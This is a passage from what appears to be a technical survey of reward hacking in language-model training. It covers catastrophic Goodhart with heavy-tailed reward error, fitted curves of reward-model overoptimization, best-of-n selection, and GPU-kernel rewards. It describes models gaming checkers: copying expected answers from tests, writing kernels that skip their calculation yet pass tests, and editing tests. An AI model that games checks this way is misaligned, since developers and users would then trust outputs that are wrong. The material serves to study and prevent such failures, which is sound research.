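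A model that cannot represent the best policy may favour whichever passing outputs are easiest for it to produce. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first token equals the last. The base policy passes 35% of the time. The trained policy sees only the previous token, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, 97% of its outputs are 000. Under the best policy, the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 would make up about 49% of outputs. Large language models are much more flexible, and Dymetman presents the extension to them as a qualitative prediction. But the same pressure favours a wrong way to pass wherever it is simpler than the right one, as a lookup table is simpler than the full leap-year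 rule.

GRPO's groups are also too small to produce the extreme advantages in the theory. With s = 10⁻⁴, the theoretical gap in advantage between a pass and a fail is about 100. In a group of eight with one pass, the gap is 3.0, and more than 99.9% of groups contain no pass and give no signal. The theory also leaves out clipping, a standard part of GRPO that limits how much each update gains from changing an output's probability. Small groups and clipping both make the first jump much smaller than the formula predicts, so the formula doesn't show how quickly training approaches the optimum.

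Finally, the exact solution treats each prompt separately, so a wrong answer that passes on one prompt has no effect on another. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes the two-entry list more likely can also make the model more likely to copy expected answers from the tests in other tasks. If copying passes on many prompts, each of them reinforces it, and it can become common even on prompts where the base policy almost never did it.

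## Heavy-tailed and light-tailed scoring error

A pass/fail reward cannot exceed 1, which limits how much any one output can add to the average. Reward models and speed measurements often have no such ceiling. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied whether limiting KL divergence still protects against scoring errors in that case. They write the proxy reward U as the true value V plus an error X:

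U = V + X.

Whether a checker's rare errors become common model behaviour depends largely on how fast the probability of a very large error falls as the error grows. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(kx), grows without limit for every positive k. For example, an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x above 1) is heavy-tailed. It exceeds 10 once in 100 samples and 1,000 once in a million. An error that exceeds x with probability e^(−x) is light-tailed. It exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 samples and 1,000 about once in 10⁴³⁴. The normal distribution has an even lighter tail.

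A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat scores as heavy-tailed in practice if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range.

### A higher average for almost no KL

Their central result has a short proof. Take a score that averages zero under the base policy, and let F(t) be the probability that it exceeds a threshold t. Now raise the total probability of outputs above t to c/t, without changing the proportions among them or among the rest. This moves a probability of c/t − F(t) from outputs that average below zero to outputs that score above t, so the average rises by more than

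t(c/t − F(t)) = c − tF(t).

If the score has a finite mean, tF(t) tends to zero as t grows, which leaves a gain of at least c. For t above c, the KL cost is at most

(c/t) ln(1/F(t)).

Under a heavy tail, F(t) eventually exceeds e^(−kt) for any positive k. Then log(1/F(t)) is less than kt, and the KL divergence is less than ck. Since k can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence tends to zero as t grows, for any fixed c. Under the tail e^(−t), log(1/F(t)) equals t, and the KL divergence tends to c.

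The table gives the exact costs for c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, tail 1/t² | KL cost, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 nats | 9.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.00 nats |

In every row, the average rises by about 20 under the heavy tail, where outputs above t average 2t, and by about 10 under the light tail. An exponential tilt raises the light-tailed average by 10 with the least KL divergence, but it still requires 7.6 nats.

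In the last row, outputs above a million become ten million times likelier under the heavy tail, going from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵. The KL divergence barely rises because 99.999% of outputs are almost exactly as likely as before. A cap on the probability ratio would prevent this increase. A chi-squared penalty would grow sharply, since the average ratio C rises from 1 to about 101. But it would give little protection if the tail were t^(−1.5), which still has a finite mean, because C would rise only to 1.1 and would tend to 1 as t grew.

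### What each theorem needs

The proof concerns a distribution of scores, but it carries over to language models. A model that writes token by token can produce any distribution over complete texts, so some policy raises the probability of exactly the texts that score above t. Kwa and colleagues combine this with four other results:

| Setting | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small KL divergence, heavy tail | Proxy heavy-tailed with a finite mean; true value light-tailed | Some policies have KL tending to zero and an average proxy reward growing without limit, with no gain in true value |
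| Limited KL divergence, light tail | Proxy light-tailed | A KL limit also limits the average proxy reward, and the gain tends to zero with the KL |
| KL penalty, light tails | Error and true value light-tailed and independent; true value has no upper limit | The best policy's average true value grows without limit as β tends to zero |
| Keeping only scores above t, heavy tail | Error independent, with a tail slightly more regular than heavy-tailed and sufficiently heavier than that of true value | Average true value returns to its base level as t grows |
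| Keeping only scores above t, light tail | Error independent, with a tail that falls faster than any exponential; true value has no upper limit | Average true value grows without limit as t grows |

They call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It doesn't require the error to be independent of true value. True value doesn't rise because it is light-tailed, and a light-tailed quantity can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero.

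Suppose true value and error are independent and normally distributed, a simple case of light tails. Under a KL penalty, the best policy raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. If true value has variance 1 and error has variance 4, the policy at β = 0.5 gains 2 in true value and 8 in error. Most of the proxy's gain comes from error, but true value keeps rising as β falls.

Keeping only the outputs above a threshold resembles choosing the best of many samples. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a scorer gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus an independent error. The share of correct answers among the high scorers depends on the error's tail:

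| Score above | Error with tail 1/x² | Error with tail e^(−x) | Normal error, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 94% |
| 10 | 55% | 73% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 73% | almost 100% |

With heavy-tailed error, an error above 99 is only slightly more common than one above 100, so a correct answer is barely more likely than an incorrect one to score above 100. With normally distributed error, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as common as one above 10, so nearly every answer that scores above 10 is correct.

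El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a related result by studying the correlation between a goal and its measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure.

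The tail of true value also matters. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post about the result, expected error and true value to have similarly heavy tails. If they were independent with identical heavy tails, about half of all extreme scores would come from extreme true value, so selecting high scores would still work.

### When the error depends on the true value

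Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption, and they show that a weaker one is not enough. In their counterexample, true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet a score above 10 almost always comes from a mediocre output with a large error, because a true value above 10 is far rarer. As the threshold rises, average true value tends to 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a high score still favours the top of the range from −1 to 1.)

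Light-tailed errors can also make selection harmful. Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, wrong answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and both are equally common. Then 86% of answers scoring above 4 are correct, but this falls to 50% above 6 and 0.13% above 9. The wider spread of the wrong answers' scores eventually outweighs their lower mean.

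Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, prove that best-of-n accuracy tends to zero as n grows whenever the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed and the wrong answers' scores have the larger variance. They then used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. They report average variances for each reward model on three combinations of benchmark and generator, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of these 18 comparisons. In 71% of individual cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger variance.

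With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% with 32 samples to 39.5% with 8,192, but accuracy on the subset of problems where more sampling eventually hurt fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. The 71% is not the share of problems on which best-of-n fails. The condition is a poor guide, probably partly because variance counts low scores as well as high ones. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, the wrong answers' scores were skewed towards the low end, so some of their extra variance came from very bad answers that best-of-n would never pick.

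*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption. In its model, a light-tailed error can drive expected true value to zero as the score threshold rises, and the value falls faster when the tail is lighter. A light tail is therefore reassuring only with some evidence about how errors relate to true value. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing a reward model could lower true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true value explains this.

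### Whether training would find these policies

The theorem for heavy tails shows that certain policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are only one of many families that score well. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which could let true value grow too. The heavy-tailed outputs may also be too rare to sample. In the last row of the KL table, they have a base probability of 10⁻¹², so a training run that draws a few million samples from the base policy would almost certainly never see one.

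They are more worried about training that caps KL divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its ordinary outputs and the frequency and size of its extreme errors. Once the average proxy reward is very large, ordinary quality contributes almost nothing to it. Giving up some quality then frees part of the KL budget for larger errors.

To test whether this could happen, the researchers trained Pythia-1B with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and a KL target of 0.5. They used a reward model as a stand-in for true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the outputs were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

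Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made rewards heavy-tailed without changing the ranking of outputs by raising each reward's absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and scored its outputs with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Under penalties based on Rényi divergence, the scores typically rose and then levelled off. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of C, so it penalizes large probability ratios much more than KL does.

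Best-of-n would select exactly the same outputs before and after this transformation, because it uses only their ranking. Training on the score itself also depends on how far apart the scores are, so stretching the top of the scale can ruin a training run without affecting best-of-n.

### Measurements of real scorers

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling-7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which could have been heavy-tailed or light-tailed.

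Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. A policy that kept only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's outputs would have the same divergence and gain far more.

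Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that reward distributions are often skewed but that their upper tails closely follow a normal curve. When Yano and colleagues fitted distributions to reward-model scores, allowing for skew usually improved the fit much more than allowing for heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails for their experiment.

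These findings are about the total score, so they suggest that the error is light-tailed but don't prove it. They also give little evidence about outputs too rare to appear in 30,000 samples, and a modest KL budget can still make such outputs common.

Optimization can reach such outputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, including some that decode to nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. A tail heavier than normal can still be light in the theorem's sense, but the experiment shows that the scores of ordinary text can poorly predict the scores a trained policy will get.

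The choice of scale can also create or hide a heavy tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, used a toxicity classifier to score four language models' responses to 30,000 prompts each. The standard estimate of tail shape is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential-like ones and negative for bounded ones. On the raw scores it was between 0.9 and 1.2, apparently very heavy, although the scores were probabilities and could not exceed 1. After conversion to log-odds, which have no upper limit, it was between −0.18 and 0. Small samples were also misleading, since adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to change the estimate by 0.28 in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000.

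The term "heavy-tailed" can cause confusion because papers use it differently. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) call a score between 0 and 1 heavy-tailed if many outputs score close to 1. In their model, the probability of scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), so a larger κ means a heavier tail. At κ = 5, 40% of outputs score above 0.99, while at κ = 0.5 only one in 10,000 does. In the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, the danger comes from scores that are rare and enormous.

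### Why a pass/fail reward behaves differently

The average of a pass/fail reward is the pass rate, so it can rise by 10 percentage points only if 10 more outputs in every 100 pass. A few rare outputs cannot raise it much because no output earns more than 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that a KL divergence of K nats can change the average of any reward between 0 and 1 by at most √(K/2). The 0.00015 nats that raised the heavy-tailed average by 20 could therefore raise a pass rate by at most 0.9 percentage points.

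In the heavy-tailed example, only one output in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, so an auditor would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. The auditor could detect the problem more easily from the reward log, where the average would be far above the median. With a pass/fail reward, wrong outputs that raise the pass rate by 10 points must be common enough to show up in a small sample, but no individual reward looks unusual, so the auditor has to recognize that the outputs are wrong.

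The heavy-tailed policies do little damage to true value unless the rare outputs are very harmful, because they leave ordinary outputs almost unchanged. But wrong outputs that pass a checker have to become frequent to raise the reward much, and they may then replace correct ones.

### An unbounded score after the tests

Some training setups combine the two kinds of reward. A program must first pass its tests, and then it earns more the faster it runs. Developers use such rewards to train models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a graphics chip's calculations.

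Suppose nearly all of a model's kernels are correct and run 1.5 times as fast as the reference, but one in a million skips the calculation, still passes the tests and is measured as 10,000 times as fast. If the reward is the speedup, raising this kernel's frequency to 0.1% lifts the average reward from 1.5 to about 11.5 and uses 0.006 nats of KL divergence. With a pass/fail reward, the same change would add nothing, because the other kernels already pass. With the speedup reward, the frequency could rise beyond 0.1%. Producing this kernel every time uses 13.8 nats, and at any ordinary β the resulting penalty is trivial compared with a reward of 10,000. An ordinary KL penalty would therefore favour making this kernel the model's usual answer, although a tight KL budget would keep it rare.

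Developers often limit the speed reward for this reason or to reduce the effect of noisy timings. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) takes the logarithm of the speedup and stops increasing the reward once the speedup reaches 16-fold. *CUDA-L1* (2025) smooths and clips sharp increases in reward, whether or not the solution is legitimate, and has another model check large jumps for cheating.

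*AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct results and up to 1.5 for speed. The speed reward reaches its maximum at a fourfold speedup, so the kernel that skips its work would earn 2.9, compared with about 1.53 for a correct kernel with a 1.5-fold speedup. The cap removes the extreme reward, but the gap of 1.37 is still large relative to the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the wrong kernel's odds by about 900,000, which raises a base probability of one in a million to about 48%.

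Rewarding raw speedup does not always lead to visible cheating. *CUDA Agent* (2026) compared this reward with fixed rewards for reaching performance milestones. Correctness was similar, but the model trained on raw speedup wrote substantially less well optimized kernels, which the paper links to noisy runtime ratios.

Clipping can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit, which is heavy-tailed. If its training reward is clipped, all profits above the limit receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour an enormous gain over a large one.

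GRPO limits extreme rewards differently, by dividing by the standard deviation within each group. If one kernel in a group of eight earns 10,000 and the others earn between 0 and 3, its advantage is about 2.65, and would be the same if it earned a million. The other seven each get about −0.38. A correct kernel with a threefold speedup is therefore discouraged almost exactly as much as one that fails the tests.

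## Measured curves of proxy and gold reward as optimization grows

Measuring gold reward is expensive because people would have to judge thousands of outputs at every stage of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people, and many later studies follow their design.

The researchers used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label which output in each pair was better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning (RL) with PPO, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. They report gold reward in standard deviations, with the base policy's average at zero.

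### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measure optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, gold reward closely followed

d(α − βd),

and for RL it followed

d(α − β ln d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. This β is not the KL penalty, which has the same symbol. In both formulas, the α term produces the rise and the β term produces the later fall.

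For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). Gold reward therefore peaks at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²) nats, where it equals α²/(4β). For RL, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so gold reward peaks when ln d = α/β − 1, where it equals βd.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. The table compares this curve with one for β = 0.4. Both values of β are invented.

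| Samples | KL (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 | −0.42 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

At β = 0.2, the peak is so flat that the best of 100 samples is almost as good as the best of 10,000. At β = 0.4, the peak comes at about 12 samples, and the best of 1,400 is no better than a single draw. Halving β quadruples the KL divergence at the best-of-n peak. The RL peak is even more sensitive to β. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves it from 7.4 to 403 nats.

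Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which means it probably fails near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten samples by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Their proxy scores rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above the correct one, so its scores can differ from what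 people want, but the experiment measures only the gap between the two reward models.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward fell less after its peak. For best-of-n, α and β both changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, a single α fitted every proxy size and only β changed.

More training data also helped, though less predictably. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the constants didn't follow a clean formula. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

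Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter language model as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score. With only two sizes tested, these results may not hold for today's much larger models.

RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain in gold reward or the same amount of overoptimization. This is the opposite of the worst case, in which a trained policy uses its whole KL budget on the blind spot. A policy can change in ways that affect neither reward, and these changes still add to the KL divergence. At equal proxy reward, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, although RL reached a higher peak.

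At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty to RL raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty affected gold reward much as stopping training early would. This is compatible with the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues in which a KL penalty prevented a collapse, since stopping a run near its peak would also prevent one. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slowed the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty.

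### Which parts of the curves have proofs

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial, so the exact shapes, the constants and the trends with proxy size are all fits. The early rise with √KL has more behind it. Mroueh proves that if a reward's tails under the base policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, its average can rise by at most a constant times √KL. For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, the limit is

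σ√(2·KL),

or about 1.41d in the units of Gao and colleagues. It applies to gold and proxy reward alike, whatever the method of optimization. It also confirms that the RL formula breaks down near zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula exceeds the limit at any divergence below 0.19 nats.

For the best policy under a KL penalty, the proxy reward has an exact formula. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gain depends on the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. The tilting formula shows why: the log-ratio of new to old probability is the reward divided by the penalty β, minus a constant. Comparing its average under the two policies gives

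proxy gain = β[KL(π‖π0) + KL(π0‖π)].

On a prompt with a base pass rate of 10⁻⁴ and a penalty of 0.1, the two divergences are 5.71 and 1.16 nats. The gain is therefore 0.69, which matches the pass rate calculated earlier.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward, because with such noise gold reward keeps rising, as shown earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute the initial shortfall of gold reward to this kind of noise, and most of the later fall to the proxy's mistakes on outputs unlike its training data. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

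Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the amount of training data. In their model, all possible outputs have independent, normally distributed gold rewards, and all information about these rewards comes from M comparisons. If each output has a chance p of being a candidate answer to a given prompt, the gold gain is at most

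σ√(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

When pM = 1,000, this limit stops rising once KL reaches 7.6 nats, and ten times as much data raises that threshold by only 2.3 nats. A proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons stays within a constant factor of the limit at any KL budget, so the theory can explain why gold reward levels off but not why it falls.

They then repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples. The highest gold gain grew roughly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80% for √M. Returns to data therefore diminished sharply in this experiment, but the fits for that proxy are too close to tell √(ln M) from ln M.

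### Why there is often only one peak

For best-of-n, the whole gold curve follows from a single function. Rank the base policy's outputs by proxy score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let r(u) be the average gold reward at rank u. If no two outputs tie, the expected gold reward is

∫₀¹ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue that gold reward changes direction at most once as the number of samples, n, grows. They distinguish four cases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start.

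The theorem's claim about any bounded gold reward is too broad. Suppose a scorer ranks answers so that the bottom half are wrong, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are correct, those from the 99th to the 99.9th are wrong, and those above that are correct. Best-of-n accuracy is 93% with six samples, falls to 30% with 250 and rises to 99% with 5,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion holds if r(u) turns at most once, because averaging over the best-of-n distribution can remove turns but not add them.

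Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower gold reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks responses correctly, so extra samples never lower gold reward.

To find the peak, differentiate the integral with respect to n and set the result to zero:

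∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0.

Suppose r(u) = u − 0.5u¹⁰. Gold reward then rises with rank up to about the 84th percentile, where it is 0.75, and falls to 0.5 at the top. Expected gold reward peaks at n ≈ 6.3 samples. It is 0.45 with one sample, 0.67 with six and 0.54 with 100.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically. It requires gold scores for a set of outputs that includes enough top-ranked ones to show where r(u) starts to fall. Yano and colleagues propose a criterion that estimates the risk of oversampling using only proxy scores. However, they designed it for scorers whose scores clearly separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so it may fail on the prompts where the scorer is most misleading.

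### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws many samples but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, and λ sets how strongly it favours high scores. Khalaf and colleagues show that gold reward stops improving at the λ where proxy rank and gold reward have zero covariance among the outputs returned. Beyond this point, outputs with higher proxy scores tend to have lower gold rewards.

One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the relation between proxy and gold reward reversed for the top-scoring ones. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft selection with the best λ raised gold reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. A more realistic test used small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a larger reward model, and 12,600 scored responses to each of 800 prompts. Where gold reward rose and then fell, choosing n or λ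 well kept it at its peak. Where the proxy always conflicted with gold reward, the best choice was to ignore the proxy.

Aminian and colleagues analyse the same rule through its regret, the amount by which its gold reward falls short of the best possible. They convert both rewards to ranks between 0 and 1. Let e be the proxy's largest error on any output, and let P and G be the base probabilities of the outputs that proxy and gold rank highest. With unlimited samples, the regret of best-of-n is at most

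e(1/√P + 1/√G).

This bound stays finite, unlike the one by Huang, Block and colleagues, in which the harm from scoring errors grows with n. But it gives no protection against a rare blind spot. If P and G are both 10⁻⁴, the bound is 200e. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the proxy misplaces no output by more than half a percentile. A wrong output at the top of the proxy's ranking has an error close to 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

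The bound for soft best-of-n replaces the largest error with an average that gives extra weight to large errors, and adds a term for the reward lost by not always choosing the top-scoring sample. Softening lowers the bound only if it reduces the error term by more than it adds. Aminian and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter language model, prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and up to 256 samples. With a weak reward model, best-of-n responses became less harmless at large n, and softening reduced the decline. The effect was small, with harmlessness scores staying between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85.

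### Penalizing unusual outputs

A different remedy is to distrust high scores on unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of this error from each answer's score before choosing the one with the highest result.

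The tests of the method used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 samples, and an answer counted as good only if it was correct. The network trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the other two benchmarks tested whether the method transfers. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
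| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on the two harder benchmarks, the reward model's scores made selection worse, and the best results came from ignoring them and choosing the most typical answer.

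Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty would miss a wrong answer that looks typical, and it might be large for a correct but unusual solution.

### Robot control with a faulty simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied best-of-n for a simulated robot arm. A fixed policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A second simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence before planning again. They gave this second simulator one of three faults: 10-centimetre noise in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to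 commands, or an arm that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times in each condition.

Even with a faulty simulator, more candidates helped a little on average. With one candidate, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of episodes and broke a safety constraint in 10.3%. With 75 candidates and a faulty simulator, the rates were 47.0% and 9.1%, averaged over the three faults. With an accurate simulator, they were 49.8% and 4.5%. The faults removed about half of the gain in safe completion and about four-fifths of the reduction in constraint violations.

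Some tasks showed the rise and fall. In one group that tested safety around people, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. In a larger set of runs, it fell similarly, from 77% to 64%. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, so although the cases show that a fall can happen, they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

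With 75 candidates and the best of four settings, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for the weak arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% for the strong arm. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The gain was only 1.3 points with noisy object positions, and no single setting was best for all three faults.

### What carries over to a pass/fail checker

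If the selector breaks ties at random, a pass/fail checker makes r(u) a single step, because all failing outputs share one average gold reward and all passing outputs share another. If passing outputs are more often correct than failing ones, the step goes up and more samples never reduce accuracy on that prompt. As shown earlier, the same holds for the best policy under a KL penalty, so neither method produces a peak followed by a fall.

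The early rise with √KL also occurs with a pass/fail checker. For small changes, the pass rate rises by about √(2s(1−s)) times d, where s is the base pass rate and d is √KL. But under best-of-n, KL stops growing at ln(1/s), where every selected answer passes. For the middling leap-year model, this limit is only 0.60 nats, far below the KL at which gold reward peaked in Gao and colleagues' measurements. Gold reward levels off there at the precision ceiling, though the average payoff over many prompts can still fall if wrong results are heavily penalized.

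The peak returns when the selector ranks the passing outputs. In the earlier example, where the selector returns the shortest passing program, it picks the two-entry list (b = 0.0001) whenever that list is sampled. Accuracy peaks at 99.97% with three samples, then falls to 99.0% with 100, 90% with 1,000 and 37% with 10,000. The curve is almost flat until n approaches 1/b and then drops steeply, so a formula fitted to the first 100 samples would give little indication of the drop. The curves of Gao and colleagues may be smoother partly because they average over many prompts and errors, each with its own threshold.

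Khattar and colleagues tested a selector of this kind. It discarded every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the most predicted progress. With noisy object positions, the number of unsafe actions it selected on the same set of saved decisions rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Some of the increase may come from counting more decisions. With five candidates, the researchers left out 268 decisions because no action passed the filter, but with 75 they included them all.

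With small n and strong tests, the problem may not appear. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents in which a second model chose each action from several candidates. A judge labelled 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking, including nine at n = 4 and four at n = 8. The judge looked for cheating such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, so the count leaves out ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass.

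Training can lower gold reward in ways that filtering cannot, because it can change the mix of outputs that earn the same proxy reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RL with imperfect automated rewards steadily raised a 2-billion-parameter model's proxy reward in one setting while its score from a separate oracle fell. The rise in proxy reward came disproportionately from outputs that the oracle rejected.

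## Repeated policy updates: discovery, reinforcement and takeover

Best-of-n always draws from π0, and the best policy under a KL penalty is a single reweighting of π0. Policy-gradient training instead draws each batch from the policy that earlier updates produced. For a rare error to become common under this training, it has to appear in some batch, receive enough reward to become more likely, and then grow in probability faster than the correct outputs that also pass.

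### Every rollout in the run is a draw

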